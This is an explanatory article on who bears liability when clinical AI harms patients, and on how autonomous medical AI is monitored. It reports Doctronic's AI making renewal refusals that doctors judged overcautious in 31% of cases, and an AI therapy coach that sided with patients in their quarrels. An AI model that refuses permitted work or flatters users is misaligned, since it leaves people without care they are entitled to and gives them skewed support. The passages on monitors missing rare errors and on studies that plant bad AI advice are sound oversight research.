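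The Law Commission published its provisional proposals on 8 October 2026. Software and AI systems would count as products however the supplier delivers them, including by download. Online marketplaces, fulfilment companies and UK representatives of foreign manufacturers could also be liable. Courts would have a more structured way to decide what counts as a defect. In cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, there would be a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism".

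The Law Commission also proposes changing the time limit for claims, which now normally expire ten years after the producer supplied the product, even if the patient did not know about the injury. The period would restart when a producer substantially modifies the product, and would extend to 25 years for harm that stays hidden. The longer limit could help someone whose cancer an AI system missed years earlier. Developers would keep their existing defences, with some updates for digital products. One of these defences covers undiscoverable defects, which favours makers of opaque software.

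None of this is law. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament in late 2027. The government would then have to introduce a bill, so the 1987 Act will probably continue to apply to English patients and clinicians for some years.

### The National Commission's report

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the medicines and devices regulator set up in 2025, approached liability through safety regulation. Its members agreed that unclear liability was a significant blocker to adoption, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*.

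Many of the 761 people and organisations that answered its call for evidence also criticised the law. According to the MHRA, between 77% and 88% of each main group said that the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had gaps. Three quarters of patients and members of the public, and half of health professionals, called existing laws unfit for AI. But most industry respondents (62%) thought the laws generally work despite some gaps, and another 14% thought they were sufficient. As might be expected, those who might be harmed were more critical than those who might have to pay. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the percentages are a poor guide to views in the wider population. Respondents also disagreed about whether the professional, the healthcare provider or the manufacturer should be liable.

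The Commission's report, published on 10 September 2026, recommends a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state which risk controls each side will maintain, partly to prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also wants the health department to bring healthcare organisations together to ensure that patients can get redress after poor care involving AI.

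Medical Protection, the trading name of the Medical Protection Society, welcomed the report's warning that clinicians could become a liability sink and agreed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. But it called the lack of specific recommendations on updating product liability law "disappointing". It is right that none were made, and a recommendation from the National Commission might have put useful pressure on ministers. But the National Commission's job was to advise a device regulator, and the Law Commission published its own proposals four weeks later. The main effect of the omission is that the government's acceptance of all 44 recommendations on 6 October, recorded in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), does not commit it to changing the law on who pays.

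Staged authorisation is the proposal in the report that most clearly raises the question of who pays. New models would enter the NHS early, under close supervision and tight limits, and receive fuller authorisation if they performed well. Suitable hospitals would first have to show they were ready for AI. The government has agreed only to explore the idea, and will publish a timetable for all the recommendations by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

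Under early authorisation, clinicians supervise software before anyone knows much about where it fails. That is a good reason to make the authorisation conditional on an indemnity from the developer or cover from a shared fund. The contracts that the Commission recommends could include such a term, but a list of risk controls would not by itself oblige anyone to pay compensation. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, has published separate guidance on how its schemes apply to AI.

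### Developer liability in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and no federal statute determines who pays when clinical AI injures a patient. An expert report with Derek Angus of the University of Pittsburgh as first author warned of complex disputes over responsibility, according to Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* (2025).

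A patient who sues the developer may fail at the start if the court decides that decision support is not a product. If the court decides it is a product, the developer can rely on the "learned intermediary" rule, under which the maker of a drug or device generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. This rule helps a developer whose instructions told the doctor to check every output. Federal law may also block the claim. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that it blocks most state claims about the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market through less demanding routes, which give their makers much less protection.

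American law on liability for software is changing, though so far mainly outside medicine. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot that a mother blamed for her teenage son's death. Since January 2026 California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. We can infer little from either about a recommender system in a hospital, where a doctor decides whether to follow the software's recommendation and the developer can blame the doctor instead.

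### The warfarin case under three systems

The Medical Protection Society's hypothetical case of the woman on warfarin is a useful test because both the software and the GP did something wrong. The practice had entered her recent blood tests into the AI system. The GP raised her dose on the system's advice, despite her recent stomach illness, and she had a serious bleed a week later. A hospital test showed that her blood was taking far too long to clot.

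Under current English negligence law, she would probably sue the GP. She would have to show that no responsible body of GPs would have raised the dose, given her blood results and what she had said, and that the extra warfarin caused the bleed. The illness helps her case because the GP knew about it. If she wins, the state-backed scheme for GPs pays the damages, assuming this was NHS work. The scheme could try to recover a share from the developer, but would probably have to prove that the developer was negligent. So the society is right that the GP could be held wholly liable, though the GP would not personally pay. If the court finds that the GP acted reasonably, she may get nothing.

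Strict product liability would let her sue the developer without proving carelessness. Her case would depend on whether the system asked about recent illness, a detail the society leaves out. If the system misread accurate blood results, she has a strong claim. If it accepted only blood results and never prompted the GP to ask about illness, she can argue that a safe dosing tool would have done so. But if the GP ignored a clear warning from the system to check for illness before changing the dose, the developer can say that the tool worked as described.

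If she proves a defect, the developer must pay her in full under rules like the EU's, despite the GP's mistake. The developer can then ask the GP's side for a contribution. This is close to the outcome the society wants, in which the developer bears liability and the GP keeps clinical responsibility for the prescription.

Under a no-fault fund, she would only have to show that her treatment caused an injury the scheme covers. She very likely could, given the wrongly increased dose, a bleed within a week and a blood test showing too much anticoagulation. She would not need an expert on software or general practice. She may be paid sooner than in court, though many schemes pay less than a court would award. But the next patient with a stomach upset may get the same bad recommendation unless the fund passes its findings to the regulator or charges the developer more.

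### When an accurate tool makes a mistake

Developers have a serious objection to strict liability for dosing tools. Every tool will sometimes be wrong, as will every GP. Suppose a tool recommends an unsafe dose once in every thousand decisions, and GPs working alone do so three times. It seems odd to call the tool defective because the woman on warfarin received its one unsafe recommendation. If one error proved a defect, the developer would be insuring every patient against any harm the tool's errors caused. Treating good average accuracy as a complete defence, however, would prevent any patient harmed by such a tool from winning a claim.

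English judges have faced both sides of this problem in cases about physical products. In 2001 the High Court held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective, whether or not the blood service could have avoided the infection. The public was entitled to expect clean blood, and the infected bags differed from the rest of the supply. In 2018 the same court rejected claims over a metal-on-metal hip replacement because all artificial hips can fail, and the patients had not shown that this model was more likely than comparable ones to fail within ten years.

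A wrong dose from the warfarin tool looks more like the hip case than the blood case, because every practice runs the same software and the error does not come from a faulty copy. The patient's lawyers would have to choose a comparator, such as rival tools, unaided GPs or the accuracy the maker advertised, and decide which patients to compare. The tool could be safer than GPs on average and still recommend an unsafe dose to one in fifty patients who have recently been ill. Those patients could reasonably say that it was less safe than they were entitled to expect, whatever it did for other patients.

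Strict liability can therefore work for accurate tools, but courts have to look for a defect in how the tool handles a type of case. A single mistake justifies an investigation but doesn't prove such a defect. Finding one requires results broken down by type of patient, which developers may have but patients do not. Even a good tool will make some unavoidable mistakes, which a no-fault fund covers and strict liability does not.

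### Higher prices and careless doctors

Opponents of wider liability warn that developers will raise their prices or withdraw products. The national bioethics committees of Portugal, Spain and Italy worry in a joint opinion, the Comité de Bioética de España's *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), that European rules designed to protect patients also risk "chilling innovation". They name data protection law, device law and the AI Act rather than the new liability rules, but developers have to bear the combined cost of all of them.

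The worry has a precedent. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several American manufacturers out of the market and raised the price of the remaining vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault compensation programme funded by a tax on each dose. That history supports a shared fund for products that do far more good than harm. It is a weaker argument for leaving the law on AI unchanged. The woman's bleed costs the same whoever pays for it. At present most of that cost falls on the NHS, or on her if her claim fails, and none of it is included in the price of the software. If it were, hospitals would make better choices between dosing tools.

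The objection is partly fair, because a developer would pay for the bleeds its tool caused but earn nothing for those it prevented, except through a higher price. A small company with a good product might not survive one large claim. Compulsory insurance or a fund could deal with that better than immunity from lawsuits, which would also protect bad products. The Medical Protection Society predicts the opposite, that clearer liability will speed up adoption because doctors will trust the tools more. Nobody has yet tested either prediction on clinical AI, and the new European rules may be the first chance to do so.

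Clinicians in the NHS rarely pay damages now, and product liability would leave the professional and personal consequences of an error in place, so they would probably not take less care if someone else paid. A broad legal protection for relying on approved tools is more dangerous, because a busy doctor could easily take it as permission to stop thinking. It would be safer to limit the protection to doctors who had considered what information the tool lacked. The GP in the warfarin case, who had been told about the vomiting, would not be protected.

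Developers would adapt as well. A company that has to pay for its tool's mistakes can improve the tool, or it can narrow the intended use and add warnings to the instructions to confirm every recommendation independently. The second option is much cheaper. If courts accepted such warnings as a complete defence, liability for the tool's errors would fall on the clinician again. Regulators and courts would have to ask whether a GP with a ten-minute appointment could realistically have followed the instructions.

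## The case for letting AI act without a check on every case

If a GP with a ten-minute appointment can't realistically check every recommendation, another option is to stop requiring the check. Some doctors, investors and software makers argue that once a tool is accurate enough at a well-defined task, a person who approves each case mainly adds delay and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. They would protect patients by limiting the software to cases it handles well, testing how it performs without a clinician's help and monitoring its results in use.

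Supporters of autonomous AI also point out that clinician checks benefit manufacturers. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* calls the check "a crutch for manufacturers to defer risk out of their products". A company that can count on a doctor to catch mistakes has less reason to prove that its software rarely makes them. Hardian, a consultancy, wants more manufacturers to produce the evidence that would let clinicians rely on the output directly. It has a commercial interest in this, because its clients include the maker of an autonomous tool, but its account of the incentive is convincing.

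### When the doctor makes the answer worse

Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote an essay for *JAMA* in August 2026 with the investor Vinod Khosla, his son Neal Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skill. According to epocrates, they expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030.

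Their most contentious claim is that having a person "in (or on) the loop" to correct the AI is likely to make its performance worse. Suppose the AI is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. A doctor reviews them all, corrects 20 of the 50 errors and wrongly overrides 30 of the right answers. Together they get 940 right, 10 fewer than the AI alone.

This can clearly happen, but whether it does depends on how many right answers the doctor makes wrong and how serious the errors are. If the 20 corrected errors were fatal doses and the 30 new ones were unnecessary blood tests, the doctor did far more good than harm. The claim also applies less to some kinds of monitoring than the phrase "or on" implies. Someone who audits a sample afterwards can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the patient has already received it.

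Two of the authors would gain if health services paid for care without doctors. Vinod Khosla was the first venture investor in OpenAI (Weber, Renbarger and Dotan, 2025), and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health (Fitt Insider). Their forecast may still be right, but their confidence in it is not enough to support it.

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want to be "treated by an LLM", a large language model, in an emergency department. This reply is weak because AI need not start with chest pain. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a better one in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urging caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement. That field traditionally judges care by its structure, processes and outcomes.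 Prescribing what the guideline recommends is a process, and software can do it well without anyone having measured outcomes, such as whether patients live longer or feel better.

### Dividing the cases

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research made a more modest proposal in *Radiology* in 2025. They think radiologists and AI often work badly on the same image because radiologists can't tell when to trust the software, so the two should do separate work. In one arrangement, the AI gathers the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan first and the AI drafts the report. In a third, the AI handles clear-cut cases alone, the radiologist handles complex ones, and both contribute to some of those in between.

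Only the third removes the check on every case, and hospitals can already buy software that works this way. Hardian's client Oxipit makes a tool that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and takes them off the radiologists' list. People regularly audit a sample of its reports.

It is hard to decide which cases are easy enough for the software to handle alone. If it rates an X-ray with a faint tumour as normal with high confidence, no radiologist sees that X-ray. But a radiologist's check may not help much either, as in the Medical Protection Society's hypothetical lung cancer case. If the tool acted alone, its maker would at least be unable to blame a radiologist for the error.

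### Screening eyes without an eye doctor

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, can threaten patients' sight before they notice symptoms. People with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them because they require a separate visit to a specialist. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary clinic do the screening. In April 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

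A staff member photographs each retina twice, once centred on the area of sharpest vision and once on the optic nerve. The software checks that the photographs are good enough, then searches for signs of retinopathy, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the vessels. It combines what it finds to decide whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who do should see an eye specialist, and the others should come back in 12 months.

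If the photographs are too poor, the operator takes them again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If the software still can't read them, the patient goes to a specialist. This takes care of bad photographs but not of borderline disease, because the software gives only a yes or a no for readable photographs, even when the patient is close to the threshold.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues reported its pivotal trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. The company funded the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. The camera operators had four hours' training. Expert graders at a separate reading centre judged the same eyes from more detailed images. The software found 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease, against a minimum target of 85% set in advance,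 and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a minimum of 82.5%. It produced a result for 96% of the patients the experts could grade.

It therefore missed about one in eight of the people it was built to find. That is tolerable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly and patients are tested again in a year, although software that misses a particular kind of eye once may well miss it again. Without the AI test, patients also often have no eye examination at all. Wolf and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months.

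The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's errors when a clinic uses it as instructed. A clinic that screened an unsuitable patient, or never passed on a referral, would be responsible for that itself. Responsibility largely rests with whoever controls each step, because the doctor who ordered the test doesn't interpret the image or approve the result. Since 2019, AMA policy has also asked developers of autonomous AI to accept liability for its failures.

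### Prescribing in Utah

Utah is trying to extend the idea from testing to treatment. Its AI policy office can suspend state rules for companies that want to test a product. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). By October 2026, four companies had pilots there, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

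The first company, Doctronic, launched in January 2026. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days and cannot start a drug or change a dose. It covers about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes how a request proceeds:

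1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue blood tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal, and can also refer it to a doctor.

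Nolla Health's pilot, the second to test a new kind of decision, began in October 2026 and lets AI start a treatment. An adult with acne answers a questionnaire, scans their face from five angles, and may receive a prescription within 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. In both pilots, doctors do less as evidence builds that the software works, much as the UK's National Commission proposed for the NHS.

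| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the patient gets the drug | One doctor, for the first 250 patients | Two doctors separately, for the first 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | The next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review of samples | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
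| Conditions for moving on | Measures to report, with no pass mark | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |

Nolla's first two stages must last at least twelve weeks in total, so it can't begin sampling before the end of December. Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A doctor was authorising every renewal, so its results so far come from supervised use.

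In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97%. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data.

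The 97% is generous because the second doctor saw only the cases that had troubled the first, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. With the single reviewer's 91%, Doctronic would have missed the 95% target that Nolla has to meet. The 91% is also well below the 99.2% match with clinicians that Doctronic had advertised, according to Fortune (2026), though that figure came from a different task, treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations.

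About three months into the pilot, Utah said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Its status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also says that outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses. In April the state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot running, formed a working group with the board and has begun an independent review.

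### Who pays if the AI prescribes badly

Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that covers its AI. "We will take the risk", its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK. Its agreement with the state preserves an injured patient's legal remedies but does not specify them. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

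Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Mello also noticed that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm from its products, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to take the risk. The state did better with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms from excluding or limiting its liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's outputs, and the state reviews those terms before launch. Nolla must also have the financial resources to deploy the technology responsibly, but this requirement is vaguer than a set amount of insurance.

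Under Doctronic's agreement, a doctor may be the "named prescriber" for renewals without dealing with the patient, and the state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for that. But the promise binds only the licensing authority. In principle, a patient could still sue the doctor, who could become a liability sink, held responsible for a prescription they never considered because it carries their name. The company's insurance may make such a claim unnecessary, but requiring the company to indemnify the doctor would be safer.

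### What a sample can find

In the last stage of a pilot, most patients get a prescription that no doctor ever reviews. Whyte argued in Fortune that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. Checking only a sample of prescriptions can easily miss errors that rare.

Suppose an AI issues 500 prescriptions a month and one in 500 is harmful. A doctor reviews a random 10%, which is 50 prescriptions. The chance that all 50 are harmless is 0.998^50, or about 0.90, so the sample has only about a 10% chance of containing a harmful one. In a year the AI would issue 6,000 prescriptions, about 12 of them harmful. The doctor would review 600 and have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the 12, but on average would not review about 11 of them.

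| Share of prescriptions that are harmful | Chance that a sample of 50 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | about 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | about 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 10% | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1% | about 15,000 |

These figures assume that the doctor recognises every harmful prescription. One who notices only half would need a sample about twice as large.

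Random samples are good at finding common faults. If an update made one prescription in 20 wrong, the doctor would probably find out within a month and the company could switch the software off. Samples also give a fair estimate of average quality. But they can't protect a patient whose prescription isn't sampled, and a patient whose prescription is sampled may have taken the drug for weeks before anyone reviews it. A busier service would have the same problem. If about 100 of 50,000 prescriptions were harmful, a 10% sample would probably include about ten of them, enough to reveal the fault, but the other 90 patients would have received theirs unreviewed.

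The early stages, in which doctors review every case, have the same difficulty. If the AI harmed one patient in 500, there would be about an 82% chance that none of Nolla's first 100 patients would be harmed. There would be about an 8% chance that none of the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases would be. Spreading 250 patients over 190 drugs will also leave some drugs hardly tested. Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That would be a much better test than the 250 patients in the agreement.

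A company can improve its odds of catching errors by choosing which cases to review. For example, Nolla's doctors will review every case involving a side effect. This catches harm that patients notice and report, but not the slow damage a drug does to the kidneys.

### Monitoring 350,000 conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, chooses its cases this way. Its AI coach talks to patients between therapy sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how the company monitored 352,649 of these conversations over about ten months. They reject reviewing every reply, citing the finding Bainbridge also used, that people can sustain this kind of attention for only about half an hour. The coach is allowed to help patients practise skills and reflect, but not to diagnose, recommend medication or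 handle a crisis.

While the coach answers, a second language model assesses each message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. If it rates the concern as mild, the system asks whether the patient is safe and suggests sources of help. If it rates the concern as serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the patient's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their patients' conversations or turn the coach off.

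Another model scores every conversation afterwards for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then review some of the conversations. They prioritize safety events, look more often at low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of the rest.

The reviewers found faults that would have been hard to see in a single reply. The system was unnecessarily sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach also tended to side with patients in quarrels with others. Reviewers traced this partly to how much earlier conversation it retained, and shortening its memory helped. A clinician approving one reply at a time could easily have missed the second fault, because each reply may look kind and reasonable.

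Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the scoring model had flagged as in those it had not. The model is therefore useful for directing attention, but it may still miss most of the problems. If it flagged one conversation in 20, for instance, a fourfold difference would leave more than four-fifths of the poor conversations unflagged. Scult and colleagues do not report the share flagged, the number of conversations clinicians read, or how often the safety model missed a real emergency.

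A patient who hides their distress may give neither model anything to detect. The coach and its monitors are also all language models, so they could miss the same signs. The company's own measures of benefit have a similar weakness. A model judged that patients sounded more hopeful by the end of 62% of conversations, but this does not show that they recovered. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They can describe the system well, but someone independent of the company should measure what it misses.

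### Rare patients and changing software

Limiting what an AI may do is the usual way to deal with rare cases, but it only partly works. Doctronic's list of drugs includes flecainide, which steadies the heart's rhythm but can be dangerous for someone who has had a heart attack. A patient who has had one since the last prescription and doesn't mention it might get a renewal. The patient's own GP would probably have a letter from the hospital. In May 2026 Utah considered whether AI renewals should require access to health records from a patient's usual in-person provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended only a "soft-requirement framework". Doctronic can fairly reply that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, while its AI at least asks about new illnesses. But requiring access to the record seems worthwhile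 for the riskiest drugs on the list.

A narrow tool also misses other problems a doctor might have noticed. LumineticsCore checks for diabetic retinopathy but not glaucoma, so a patient with a clear result still needs ordinary eye examinations. Mello similarly points out that a visit to renew a prescription is a chance for preventive care. These losses are small unless the software becomes a patient's only regular contact with medicine.

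Changing performance is a harder problem for some tools than for others. The FDA authorised a fixed version of the retinopathy software, which does not keep learning from patients. Doctronic plans to update its system regularly and wants to train it on clinical outcomes. Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have found some refusals overly cautious. That may be sensible, but the tuned system is not quite the one those doctors checked. After a substantial change, the software should return to an earlier stage, especially if the change makes approval easier. Even if the software stays the same, the patients may change. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which approval for one modest use soon leads to much wider ones.

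When the software fails or a company closes, patients need people who can do the work. Doctors' loss of skill, which Emanuel and colleagues treat as a reason to prefer AI alone, could also leave patients without that backup. How much this matters depends on what the AI takes over. Eye specialists still examine everyone the retinopathy system refers, so they keep practising. Radiologists who stopped seeing normal chest X-rays might gradually become worse at recognising them, and a hospital that had cut staff because the AI was reading those X-rays could not easily take the work back.

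### Someone to answer to the patient

Parsons and Rodman argue that somebody must answer for a decision, which is difficult when an AI acts autonomously. Utah's pilots partly meet this requirement. Doctronic's patients can ask for a doctor's review at any point, and Nolla's patients can message a doctor for free. Doctronic must also tell patients how to complain to the state. These arrangements give patients someone to talk to, but the doctor who replies did not make the decision and may not be able to explain it.

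Retinopathy screening is probably a better model. A clinician who knows the patient gives them the result and arranges what happens next, while the company is liable for errors in the result. The patient has a person to turn to, and that person isn't liable for software they could not check. This works partly because the AI makes one small decision within care that a doctor still directs. It would be harder to arrange for someone whose only "doctor" is an app.

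Many health systems are not ready for that person's case anyway. Payers have no category for care without a clinician, as epocrates points out, and Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, lists malpractice responsibility among the areas that are still underdeveloped. Doctronic's agreement in Utah lasts 12 months, with one possible extension, and either side can end it sooner. But a patient may discover an injury from a renewed drug long after that, and many American malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A state that waives its rules for such a company could reasonably require malpractice coverage that outlasts the pilot.

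## Can clinicians catch AI errors?

When software acts without a clinician's check, the added harm to patients depends on how many errors the check would have caught. The natural measure is detection, the share of wrong AI outputs that clinicians reject. If a tool gives 50 wrong answers and doctors override 20 of them, detection is 40%. A doctor who rejected every answer would score 100%, so high detection shows good judgment only if the doctor also accepts most of the right answers.

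Clinicians accept wrong AI outputs for three main reasons. Some do not check the output carefully, because it seems routine or the clinic is running late. Some check it but cannot tell that it is wrong. Others suspect that it is wrong but accept it anyway, because overriding it takes time or feels risky. Extra time mainly helps the first group.

### Wrong ratings and biased predictions

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. They made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

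Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These figures only approximate detection rates, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose a different wrong rating would count as a failure. They also compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the radiologists would have misread some of the 12 mammograms on their own, so the fall in correct ratings exaggerates the harm that the wrong suggestions did.

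In a *JAMA* study the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge, from written cases and chest X-rays, whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease explained a patient's breathing failure. The clinicians first worked without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from that baseline.

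About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. This could have exposed the bias, because the biased models relied on parts of the image unrelated to the disease. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference between them and the clinicians who saw no heat map could easily be chance. A heat map like this gives the doctor a clue but no explicit warning that something is wrong, and a busy reader may be reassured just by seeing one.

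### Wrong advice from a language model

Large language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, and doctors can question them. A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors who had studied these models' weaknesses could resist bad advice from one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

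Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored their reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

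The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and in 76.1% with the altered advice. Both averages include three cases with no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That is much better than the radiologists did with wrong mammogram ratings, but the two tasks have little in common, and some doctors may have avoided an error by not consulting ChatGPT.

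The trial shows that 20 hours of training left a large gap in doctors' ability to catch AI errors, and few hospitals are likely to offer their staff a course that long. The training may still have helped, because every participant had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse.

Doctors are also vulnerable to bad advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, which makes it harder to attribute the problem to a special deference to machines. However, a faulty software update can give the same bad advice in every hospital that uses the software, whereas a consultant misleads one team at a time.

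*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. When researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from the notes of doctors who had not, they did little better than chance. The two groups also did not differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This offers some reassurance that the doctors did not adopt the assessments wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly agreed with them, and this analysis did not examine what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

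### Not looking, not knowing and not acting

An eye-tracking study comes closest to showing clinicians failing to look. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed (the share of those cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. Readers seem to have paid less attention to some areas because the software had not marked them, although a study of ten readers can't establish that firmly.

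This kind of error matters for the duty to intervene because there is no output to reject. The same is true when a sepsis alert fails to fire. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm, but a patient who never triggers one looks much like any other on the list. The original Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in an outside test across 38,455 hospitalisations.

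Other errors are visible on the screen but hard to recognise. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. The AI flagged some harmless variations, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small branch begins. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

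All the readers could see the flagged spot, so the most likely explanation is that the experienced ones knew what a harmless variation looks like. The study is small, with 30 readings in each cell. Experience also helped in the mammogram experiment, but even the very experienced radiologists there were often misled. Checking a marked spot on a scan is probably easier than choosing between adjacent BI-RADS categories for a whole mammogram. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

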